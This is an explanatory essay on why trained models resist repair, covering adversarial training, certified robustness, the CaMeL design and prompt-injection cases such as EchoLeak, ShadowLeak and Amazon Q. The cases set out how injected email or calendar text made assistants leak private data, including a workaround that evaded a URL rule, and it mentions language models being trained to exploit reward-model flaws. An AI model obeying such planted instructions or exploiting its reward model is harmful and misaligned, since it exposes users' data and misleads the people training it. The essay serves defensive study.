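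FAR.AI had hoped, like others, that trained systems were vulnerable because they were immature, and that the weakness would disappear once they reached human level. The defeats of KataGo undermined that hope. Language models also proved vulnerable, despite being general rather than narrow systems. FAR.AI also expected progress in machine learning to help attackers as much as defenders, so that the systems of 2040 would resist attacks from 2020 but fall to attacks from 2040.

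FAR.AI put the odds at 20% that someone solves the problem before AI transforms the world, 45% that the solution comes afterwards, and 35% that it never comes. It counted the problem as solved if attackers cannot in practice cause a catastrophe, even if they can still trick a system out of a little money. These odds are judgments rather than calculations, and the 45% reflects an expectation that more money, and AI systems that do research, will eventually help. FAR.AI pointed to cryptography, where codebreakers kept pace with codemakers for decades until ciphers appeared that nobody has been able to break in practice.

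Zaremba and colleagues are more hopeful. They agree that larger models brought little robustness by themselves, but see extra reasoning as a different kind of scaling because it helped against several kinds of attack that nobody had prepared the models for. Fort and Lakshminarayanan are also optimistic, because they think adversarial examples come from a mismatch between what people see and what networks learn, and that a network with more human-like vision should therefore resist them. The later attack on their classifier removed their best evidence for this idea, though it didn't refute it.

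Others doubt that the usual laboratory attack, which changes an input too slightly for people to notice, matters much. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer, Ryan Adams and colleagues looked for realistic situations in which attackers would have to keep their changes that small, and found few convincing ones. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock it over instead of altering it subtly. FAR.AI cites the same paper as a reason for more concern, because attackers who don't have to hide their changes have many more ways to succeed.

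FAR.AI thinks some exploitable systems may not be dangerous, because a well-intentioned and very capable system might repair its own weaknesses. It worries most about the trained models that developers use to judge other models. A reward model, for example, scores a language model's answers during training, and the language model's weights change to raise that score. If the reward model has a weakness, training will tend to make the language model exploit it, even without an outside attacker.

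So far, making models larger has not removed this danger. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacked three strong reward models from one series, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. The 3-billion-weight model was generally the most robust, and inserting sentences into an answer misled the largest model most often.

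## Can a weakness be repaired once it is found?

Once someone finds a flaw in hand-written software, a programmer can usually remove it completely, although the repair may come late and leaves the program's other flaws in place. The developer of a trained model can usually make an attack less likely to work, but can seldom make it impossible.

### One missing check

The repair of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, is a good example of how code can be fixed. One computer can test its connection to another by sending a short message and asking for it back. The request also includes the message's length, which OpenSSL used without checking. An attacker could send a single byte, claim it was 65,000 bytes long, and get back whatever lay next to that byte in the server's memory, which might include passwords or secret keys.

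The repair takes a few lines of code that compare the stated length with the length of what arrived and drop the request if the two don't fit. Anyone who reads those lines can see that they will stop every such request, whatever it contains. The programmers can then run OpenSSL's tests to check that valid requests still work.

Server owners still had to install the new version and replace any keys that might have leaked, and many owners are slow to do this. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm spread between Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Open-source projects often put a fix in their public code before they announce the flaw, so an attacker who watches the code may have weeks or months to use it. Most security fixes in open-source software close the hole at the first attempt, but about 7% fail to close it completely, and nearly 5% harm the program in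 some way.

### Does old code get safer?

If programmers keep removing flaws and add few new ones, a program should slowly run out of them. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, tested this on fifteen versions of the operating system OpenBSD, released over seven and a half years. In the last version, 61% of the lines were unchanged from the first, and 62% of the vulnerabilities reported during the study had been there from the start. Reports of these old flaws declined slowly, and the typical one stayed hidden for at least 2.6 years after the first version's release. Code added or changed later had at most one reported flaw per 30,000 lines, though Ozment and Schechter expected that figure to rise as people kept looking.

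Rescorla, however, had looked for the same improvement in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* and could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate for many years. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both programs became less vulnerable with time, but newer developers did not necessarily write safer code than older ones.

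All of these studies count reported flaws, so a falling count may only mean that the remaining flaws were too hard for people to find at the time. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in 2026 was in the code for nearly all of the period that each OpenBSD study covered. Repair probably makes old code safer, but we can't tell from these studies how many flaws remain.

### No faulty line to change

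Suppose a developer learns that a few stickers make its road-sign classifier classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. No single weight contains the mistake. The developer can photograph signs with stickers, label them correctly and train the network further, which slightly changes millions of weights. The network uses the same weights to recognise every other sign, so the developer has to test it on all those signs again. An attacker can also use the new weights to calculate a new sticker pattern.

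In *Securing AI*, an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Hoffman (2022) describe a repair to ordinary software as a "relatively simple and localized change to the code", but they expect repairs to trained models to be partial and to have serious drawbacks. Their example is the winner of a competition to make picture classifiers withstand subtle noise. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 79% to 62%, its training took over a billion additional images, and the same kind of noise still misled it more than half of the time.

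Cost alone can prevent a repair. OpenAI found a bug in the data for GPT-3, its main language model at the time, but decided it was not serious enough to justify retraining the model. Lohn and Hoffman put the cost of retraining at $4.6 million. A repair can also create a new weakness. A classifier that learns to spot tanks despite an attacker's efforts to hide them may become easier to fool into detecting a tank where there is none. Lohn and Hoffman conclude that many trained systems will stay vulnerable permanently, like old versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer updates, and that users will have to decide how much risk to accept.

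Even agreeing that a flaw exists takes more work for a trained model than for hand-written software. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) point out that a reported problem in a model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity. One misread photograph is weak evidence of a flaw, because every classifier misreads some. A single request that returned a server's memory was enough to prove the Heartbleed bug.

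Part of the CSET analysis is out of date. Lohn and Hoffman expected models to differ from user to user, so that one patch might not suit everybody, and they thought attacks on models were too unreliable to be very useful outside the laboratory. Their view fits a phone's face lock better than a chat assistant. Millions of people now share a few language models that run on the developers' own computers, and a jailbreak that works for one user will often work for others. If the developer finds a repair that works, it can replace the model for everyone without waiting for customers to install anything, as a company can with any program it hosts.

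### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training is the most successful general repair so far for picture classifiers. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on average. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small after an attacker has done his worst to each picture:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over |δⱼ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

θ stands for the weights, δ for the attacker's change to picture x, and E for the average over pictures and their labels y. The inner maximum is the attack, which the trainer usually computes with projected gradient descent. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the pictures that the attack produces. With ten attack steps for every picture, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

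Training can only approximate the worst-case attack, so the network learns to resist the attacks that its search finds. Those attacks use only one kind of change, up to a set size. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, describes a test of 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. It reports that the models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could pick whichever worked best.

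Defences against one kind of change, however, have made real progress. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the attacks may change each pixel by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. As of April 2026, the top network came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision transformer that did slightly better in the paper's own test but was not on the leaderboard. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, the best published result seems to come from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which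 introduced the billion-weight classifier mentioned earlier.

| Pictures and bound | Network | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | No defence | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.8% | 75.0% |
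| ImageNet, 4/255 | Previous best | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The loss of ordinary accuracy that worried Lohn and Hoffman has mostly disappeared, at least on these pictures, but training now takes more computation. Wang and colleagues used about 12 times as much computation as the previous best network on ImageNet. They limited the increase by training first on shrunken pictures with a weak two-step attack, then briefly on full-size pictures with a three-step attack. They estimate that without this shortcut they would have needed about 250 times as much computation as the previous best network.

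A fixed set of attacks can still make a defence look stronger than it is. One team added an operation to the network by Bartoldson and colleagues and seemed to raise its accuracy under attack to 75.3%. RobustBench also reports that an attack adapted to that operation lowered the figure to 73.1%, slightly below the original network's accuracy under attack.

### Where the scores level off

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computation would finish the job on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures, which came from image generators of varying quality, and fitted the resulting losses to a curve. For pictures as good as real ones, it is

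loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures and the other letters are constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E stays, whatever anyone spends.

The curve was useful in practice. It showed that the previous record-holder had used too large a network and too few pictures, and a network with less than a third as many weights beat it by about one percentage point with the same amount of training computation. The long-range forecast was much less encouraging, with accuracy under attack predicted to rise slowly and level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what the record network needed. That would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time.

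Flawed test pictures partly explain the plateau at 90%. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong, and on average labelled only about 64% of them correctly. If people would get all the other pictures right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.5%. Some attacks had changed the picture so much that it no longer showed the labelled object. The team, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge, found 727 such pictures and classed them as invalid. Excluding these pictures raises the network's score to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

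Only three researchers judged the failures, and the network was their own, so the panel was small and not very independent. The human figure is also an upper limit, because the attack targeted the network, not the people. But some of the pictures were invalid, and removing them still leaves a gap of 17 points.

Later results fit the forecast so far. Wu and colleagues gained 1.3 points over Bartoldson's record with a large vision transformer and a long training run. A year later, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still cited the plateau near 90%. But a curve fitted to one family of convolutional networks can't rule out a better method, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for one.

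### A guarantee for one picture

An accuracy under attack is only as good as the attacks in the test. Some methods give a proof instead. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described the most widely applicable of them in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, has the network classify them all, and gives the most common answer. If the network gives answer A for a share pA of all possible noisy copies, and no other answer for more than a share pB, then the winning answer stays the same for every change smaller than

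R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

R is a distance in the usual geometric sense, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The proof works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud overlaps most of the old one. The attacker does best if all the copies with other answers lie in the direction of the change. Even then, A stays ahead under any change shorter than 0.64. A change of that length moves the cloud by 1.28 standard deviations, which lowers A's share from 90% to 50% and raises its rival's from 10% to 50%.

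A distance of 0.64 is small for a large photograph. If the attacker spreads it evenly over the 150,000 numbers in an ImageNet picture, each number can change by about 0.4/255, a tenth of the usual bound in attack tests. Adding more noise gives a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. Cohen and his co-authors could guarantee the right answer against changes of up to 0.5 for 49% of ImageNet pictures. In 2022 a team including Carlini and Tramèr raised this to 71% by using an image generator to remove the noise before passing the picture to an ordinary classifier.

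The system can't try every possible noise pattern, so it estimates pA from a sample. Cohen's team used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and accepted a 0.1% risk that a certificate was wrong. But the method works on a network of any size, because it uses only the network's outputs. The generator and classifier used in 2022 together had more than 850 million weights.

Other tools look inside the network. They calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that each number in the network could take if every pixel varied within its bound, and check that the correct class would still score highest. The ranges grow looser with each layer, so the tools then split the problem into cases, and the number of cases can double with every unit in the network. The leading tools can handle networks with millions of weights. An international competition in 2022 included a picture classifier with 138 million,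 but some of the questions allowed only a single pixel to change, which is far easier to check than changes to every pixel. Developers can also train a network to be easy to verify, but this makes it much less accurate. One such network on RobustBench has a proven accuracy of 32.2% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but classifies only 44.7% of unaltered pictures correctly.

These guarantees are much narrower than a proof about code. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets its specification on every input. A robustness certificate shows only that the answer won't change if one picture is altered slightly, within a set bound. It doesn't show that the answer is right, and each new picture needs its own certificate. It also doesn't cover a sign that someone has turned sideways, because that changes nearly every pixel by more than the bound.

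The difference comes largely from the network's task. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved statements more like those proved about code. They studied small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 internal units and only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. One statement was that the network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Engineers could write that rule because every input has a plain meaning, whereas nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels.

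### Leaving the decision to written code

If a model can't be made reliable, ordinary code around it can limit the effects of its mistakes. In the learned database index, for example, a hand-written search corrected every bad prediction. The hand-written rule that kept KataGo from passing too early stopped the first adversary. It did not stop the attack that used rings of stones, because it dealt only with a mistake that someone could describe in advance.

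For an assistant that reads email and uses tools, the simplest guard of this kind is a short, fixed list of permitted actions. The model picks one and never sees the result, so text in an email can't influence it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses this and several less restrictive designs. All of them follow the principle that a model that has read untrusted text must no longer be able to trigger a harmful action.

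CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, allows much more. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to use two language models with different permissions. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the details are in the meeting notes.

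1. The first model sees the user's request and a list of tools, but none of the user's files. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document, send it.
2. An interpreter, which is hand-written software, runs this program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs something from free text, such as Bob's address, the interpreter passes the notes to a second model. This one has no tools and must answer in a fixed form, here an email address. The first model never sees the answer.
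4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Anything calculated from that value inherits the label.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, also written in code. If the policy forbids the action, the interpreter stops or asks the user.

The first three steps do roughly what a parameterised query does for a database. They set the structure of the command before any untrusted text arrives, so an instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step. It can still corrupt a value, for instance by giving the attacker's address as Bob's, which is why CaMeL needs the labels. If the policy allows a document to go only to people who already have the right to read it, the interpreter won't send it to the attacker, even if the notes cause the second model to return the attacker's address.

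CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, while an unprotected assistant completed 84%. The first version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL. CaMeL also typically used almost three times as many tokens. These drawbacks are modest compared with those of the two learned detectors, which nearly halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same test and still let most adapted attacks through.

The design rules out some of the lost tasks. If the user says "do what my manager's email asks", the first model can't plan the steps because it isn't allowed to read the email. Other tasks fail because the first model has to write a program without information about the data's format.

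The guarantee covers the assistant's actions and the flow of data, but not the content itself. A planted review can still get the assistant to recommend a bad hotel, and a false sentence in an email can still end up in its summary. A user can still jailbreak the first model. Some information can also leak indirectly. If the program fetches a web page once for every item in a private list, the page's owner can learn the list's length by counting the visits. CaMeL has a stricter mode that blocks some of these leaks but makes more tasks fail.

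The protection also depends on two pieces of ordinary software, the interpreter and the policies that somebody has to write. The interpreter has not been formally proven correct, so it may contain bugs, though a programmer can fix those one by one. Policies that are too loose let attacks through, while overly strict ones produce so many permission requests that the user approves them all without reading them.

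## Which part of a deployed AI system do attackers go for?

Researchers who attack a trained model usually want to learn about models, but thieves want money or data and don't care whether they get in through the model, the code around it or a stolen password.

### Schneier's prediction

In 2020 most research on AI security concerned attacks on models, such as altering pictures to fool them. Schneier argued in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* that real attackers would mostly get in through ordinary software flaws, because every trained model runs on a computer with other software and a network connection. Someone who wants cars to misread stop signs could calculate a pattern of stickers to put on the signs, but if he can break into the system, he can swap the labels "stop" and "45 mph" instead. People supply those labels, so the software can't detect the swap, and even a perfectly robust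 classifier would give the wrong answer.

Schneier compared this with cryptography. Academics have broken many ciphers, but attackers seldom attack the mathematics because the programs around a cipher are much less secure. He expected attackers of AI systems to mostly target the surrounding software too, as the science of securing models improved.

He also saw limits to the comparison. Trained models are far weaker than ciphers, and sending a model misleading input is using the system as intended, which is safer for the attacker than breaking into a computer. Such attacks might also scale better than hacking, which has to be done one target at a time.

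### Attackers who guess

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a collection of public reports of harm involving AI, for incidents caused by adversarial examples and found none. They then got data from a security company whose trained detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand.

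Most of those pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found simple, decades-old tricks. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) later described the 9,000 pages as evading the detector. That overstates the result, since a page sent to an expert hasn't yet reached a victim.

Attackers also have to get past more than one model. Facebook's spam detector, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has four layers that mix trained and hand-written methods. The first layers stop attacks that need many attempts, and deep networks are most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. The verdict is delayed, so a spammer may never find out which message led to his detection. Lowd and Meek's spammer, by contrast, needed to send thousands of test messages and get a clear verdict on each.

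Attackers can use skill instead of calculation. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, contestants saw only its output and tried to use as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so using fewer queries did not necessarily make an attack cheaper. Only three of 88 papers on attacking or defending trained models at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 gave a cost in money.

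Apruzzese and colleagues concede that some criminals may use gradients without anyone being able to show it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their finding for systems that watch networks for intruders, where outsiders cannot see the model's weights or query it freely. But *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker can succeed without gradients by making random changes to a file and keeping whichever works best.

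### Inside a working product

A team mostly from Microsoft had full access to the code and models of a product with millions of users, and tested it for flaws. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) report that the flaws they found were often in the hand-written logic that combined the outputs of several models. Suppose a door lock uses one model to check that the camera sees a live face and another to identify the person. If the first model accepts a printed photograph, the door can open because the second model correctly identifies the person in it, so making the second model more accurate would not help.

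The team seldom succeeded on the first attempt, though they knew everything about the system. They therefore recommend that a system stop accepting inputs after several suspicious ones. They also thought crude attacks were more likely than calculated adversarial examples and just as hard to stop.

Repairs took a long time because some of the company's programs relied on stored data that an older model had produced. Engineers had to run the old and new models side by side until the new one had processed enough data, so weaknesses in a model could persist for long periods. The team found it quicker to leave the model alone and add separate guards that engineers could update. Their account gives no counts, so we can't tell what share of the flaws lay in the code.

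Surveys cover more companies in less detail. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2020 study of industry, drew on interviews with people at 28 organisations and found that most could not detect or respond to attacks on their models. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners which attacks they had encountered and which they feared. Nothing they measured predicted which organisations would face threats. The practitioners' worries included unreliable decisions, leaks of business information and bias.

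*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a later survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, compared the six most studied attacks with how companies use AI. All six could apply in practice, but researchers often assumed the attacker had more information than a real one would. In any such survey, companies that can't detect attacks will tend to report that they have had none.

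### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and documents. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending a single email containing a prompt injection, without the victim having to click on anything.

*EchoLeak* (2025) describes an attack on Copilot that got past several defences. A classifier that looks for prompt injections let the attacker's email through. Copilot's language model then followed its instructions, collected private data and put it into a web address. Copilot removes suspicious links from its answers, but this filter missed one way of writing them. A list of permitted sites should have kept the data from reaching the attacker's server, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched the address on Copilot's behalf.

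So two trained components failed, along with a link filter and a list of permissions. The attack would probably have failed if any one of them had worked, so it is hard to blame the model or the code alone. But the email was dangerous only because the model followed the instructions in it.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers and published it in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no customer who had been attacked. People often call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, meaning only that it worked on a product in use.

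ChatGPT had a similar flaw, called ShadowLeak, when its research tool was connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden text in an email made the tool add private data to a web address and open it. OpenAI responded with a rule that ChatGPT may open only addresses it has been given, unchanged, but this blocked only one way of getting data out. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes how a researcher at the security company Radware supplied a separate address for each letter and digit. Without breaking the rule, ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening these addresses in order. OpenAI fixed this second flaw in December 2025.

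### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Some attackers aim at the model itself. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports on two searches of the public web for text meant to hijack AI agents. Google, which scans 2 to 3 billion pages a month, found pranks and harmless advice, but also instructions to steal passwords for other services or delete a user's files. Malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The security company Forcepoint found a page that gave agents complete instructions for making a PayPal payment. Neither company found a sophisticated campaign, though the same templates appeared on several sites. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

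The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a large company, Alibaba Cloud, also sent AI agents prompts asking for their operating instructions and for data from the computers they ran on. The company called this a measure against abuse and said it would stop.

Attacks on the surrounding code look much like attacks on any other server. Langflow, a program for building AI agents, had a function that ran code from anyone without requiring a login, so attackers could exploit it without a model making a mistake. In May 2025 the American cyber security agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use.

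In August 2025, attackers carried out one of the largest thefts with stolen credentials. They used access tokens from Drift, an AI chat product for sales teams, to copy customer data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. The tokens were valid, so the attackers did not have to trick the chatbot.

Credentials can also leak through an AI provider. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos put fake passwords and unique web addresses into about two million prompts to popular AI services (BagheeraAltered, 2026, *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*). Outsiders then opened the addresses and used the passwords. Dragos found evidence that attackers had broken into some providers and that some resellers of model access had read customers' prompts without permission.

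Excessive permissions are harder to classify. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) also reports that the company XM Cyber found a way for a user with very few rights in Google's Vertex AI service to take over a more powerful account and read other people's chats. Google answered that the service was "working as intended".

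The attack in the article's main case uses both Gemini and calendar settings. An attacker sends a calendar invitation with hidden instructions. When the user asks Gemini about his schedule, Gemini copies his private meetings into a new event, which many companies' calendar settings let the attacker see.

Another combined case occurred in July 2025, when an attacker used an access token with too many permissions to add a prompt to Amazon Q, Amazon's programming assistant. The prompt was an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud data. Amazon shipped the prompt in an official release, but a mistake in the attacker's code kept it from running.

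| Part that failed | Case | Did real attackers use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hidden instructions on web pages, 2025–2026 | Yes, but nobody knows how often they worked |
| Model | Alibaba Cloud's prompts to agents, 2026 | The company sent them; the agents' response is unknown |
| Surrounding code | Langflow, 2025 | Yes |
| Credentials | Drift, 2025 | Yes, against hundreds of companies |
| Credentials | Passwords planted by Dragos, 2026 | Yes |
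| Permissions | Vertex AI, 2026 | Researchers only |
| Combination | EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, 2025 | Researchers only, as far as is known |
| Combination | Gemini calendar, 2026 | Researchers only, as far as is known |
| Combination | Amazon Q, 2025 | Yes, but the attack failed |

In the table's confirmed thefts, attackers got in through code and credentials, as Schneier expected. The attacks that relied on a model making a mistake were mostly demonstrations or attempts with unknown results. The cases were selected, so counting them would not show how often each kind of attack happens.

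### Attacks that nobody records

Some attacks on AI systems may go unreported because the victims never notice them. ShadowLeak sent its data from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and his company's monitoring might have shown nothing. A successful prompt injection may also look like ordinary use, because the agent was allowed to read the files and send the message. An intruder who installs a program on a server is more likely to leave traces that an investigator would recognise.

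The number of incidents also depends on how many systems are in use. Suppose attackers break into 100 of 100,000 ordinary servers and 10 of 1,000 AI agents. The servers account for ten times as many incidents, but each agent was ten times as likely to be broken into.

Attackers also prefer whatever takes the least effort. If stolen passwords work, few people will spend weeks attacking a model, so a lack of incidents may not mean the model is robust. AI systems that make software flaws easier to find could lead attackers to target the surrounding code more, while agents with access to email and payments give them more reason to attack the model.

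### Can good design replace a robust model?

If attackers rarely target models, companies may be wasting money by making them robust. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make this argument with a simple model of costs. Suppose that an ordinary model has accuracy A, that a share p of its inputs are attacks, and that every attack succeeds. A robust model gives up z of that accuracy but does no worse on attacks than on other inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, and training costs nothing extra, the two break even when

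z = A · p

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth using only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. The extra cost of training makes it even less attractive.

Raff and colleagues then examined eight well-known cases and usually found a cheaper remedy outside the model. In China, for example, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys would have prevented much of the fraud. Other remedies include requiring a credit card before anyone can query a model, checking a random sample of its answers, and retraining it often enough that old attacks stop working.

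They still recommend robust models in some cases. Cylance sold its malware detector to the public, so attackers could analyze their own copies, and a robust model was one of the few workable defences. Governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products also have more to fear. Once a company has secured everything else, the model may become the easiest target.

None of the eight cases involves an assistant that reads untrusted text and acts on it, and several of the remedies don't suit such an assistant. A credit card check keeps out suspicious users, but it doesn't stop an outsider from attacking through an email to the user. Checking a sample of answers afterwards can't recall a file the assistant has already sent.

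The costs are also very unequal. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same reasoning gives

z = A · p · r / (1 − p + p · r)

For r = 100, with the other numbers unchanged, the break-even loss rises from about 1 percentage point to 48. An assistant that misunderstands a request wastes a few minutes, whereas one that obeys a thief can give away a company's records, so r could easily be 100 or more. But no available language model yet reliably withstands prompt injection, even with a loss that large.

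Ordinary code around the model, as in CaMeL, can still provide much of the defense, but not when a user asks an agent to do whatever his manager's email says. The code can check who sent the email and forbid certain actions, but if the manager has forwarded a stranger's text, a person or a model still has to judge which sentences are the manager's own requests.
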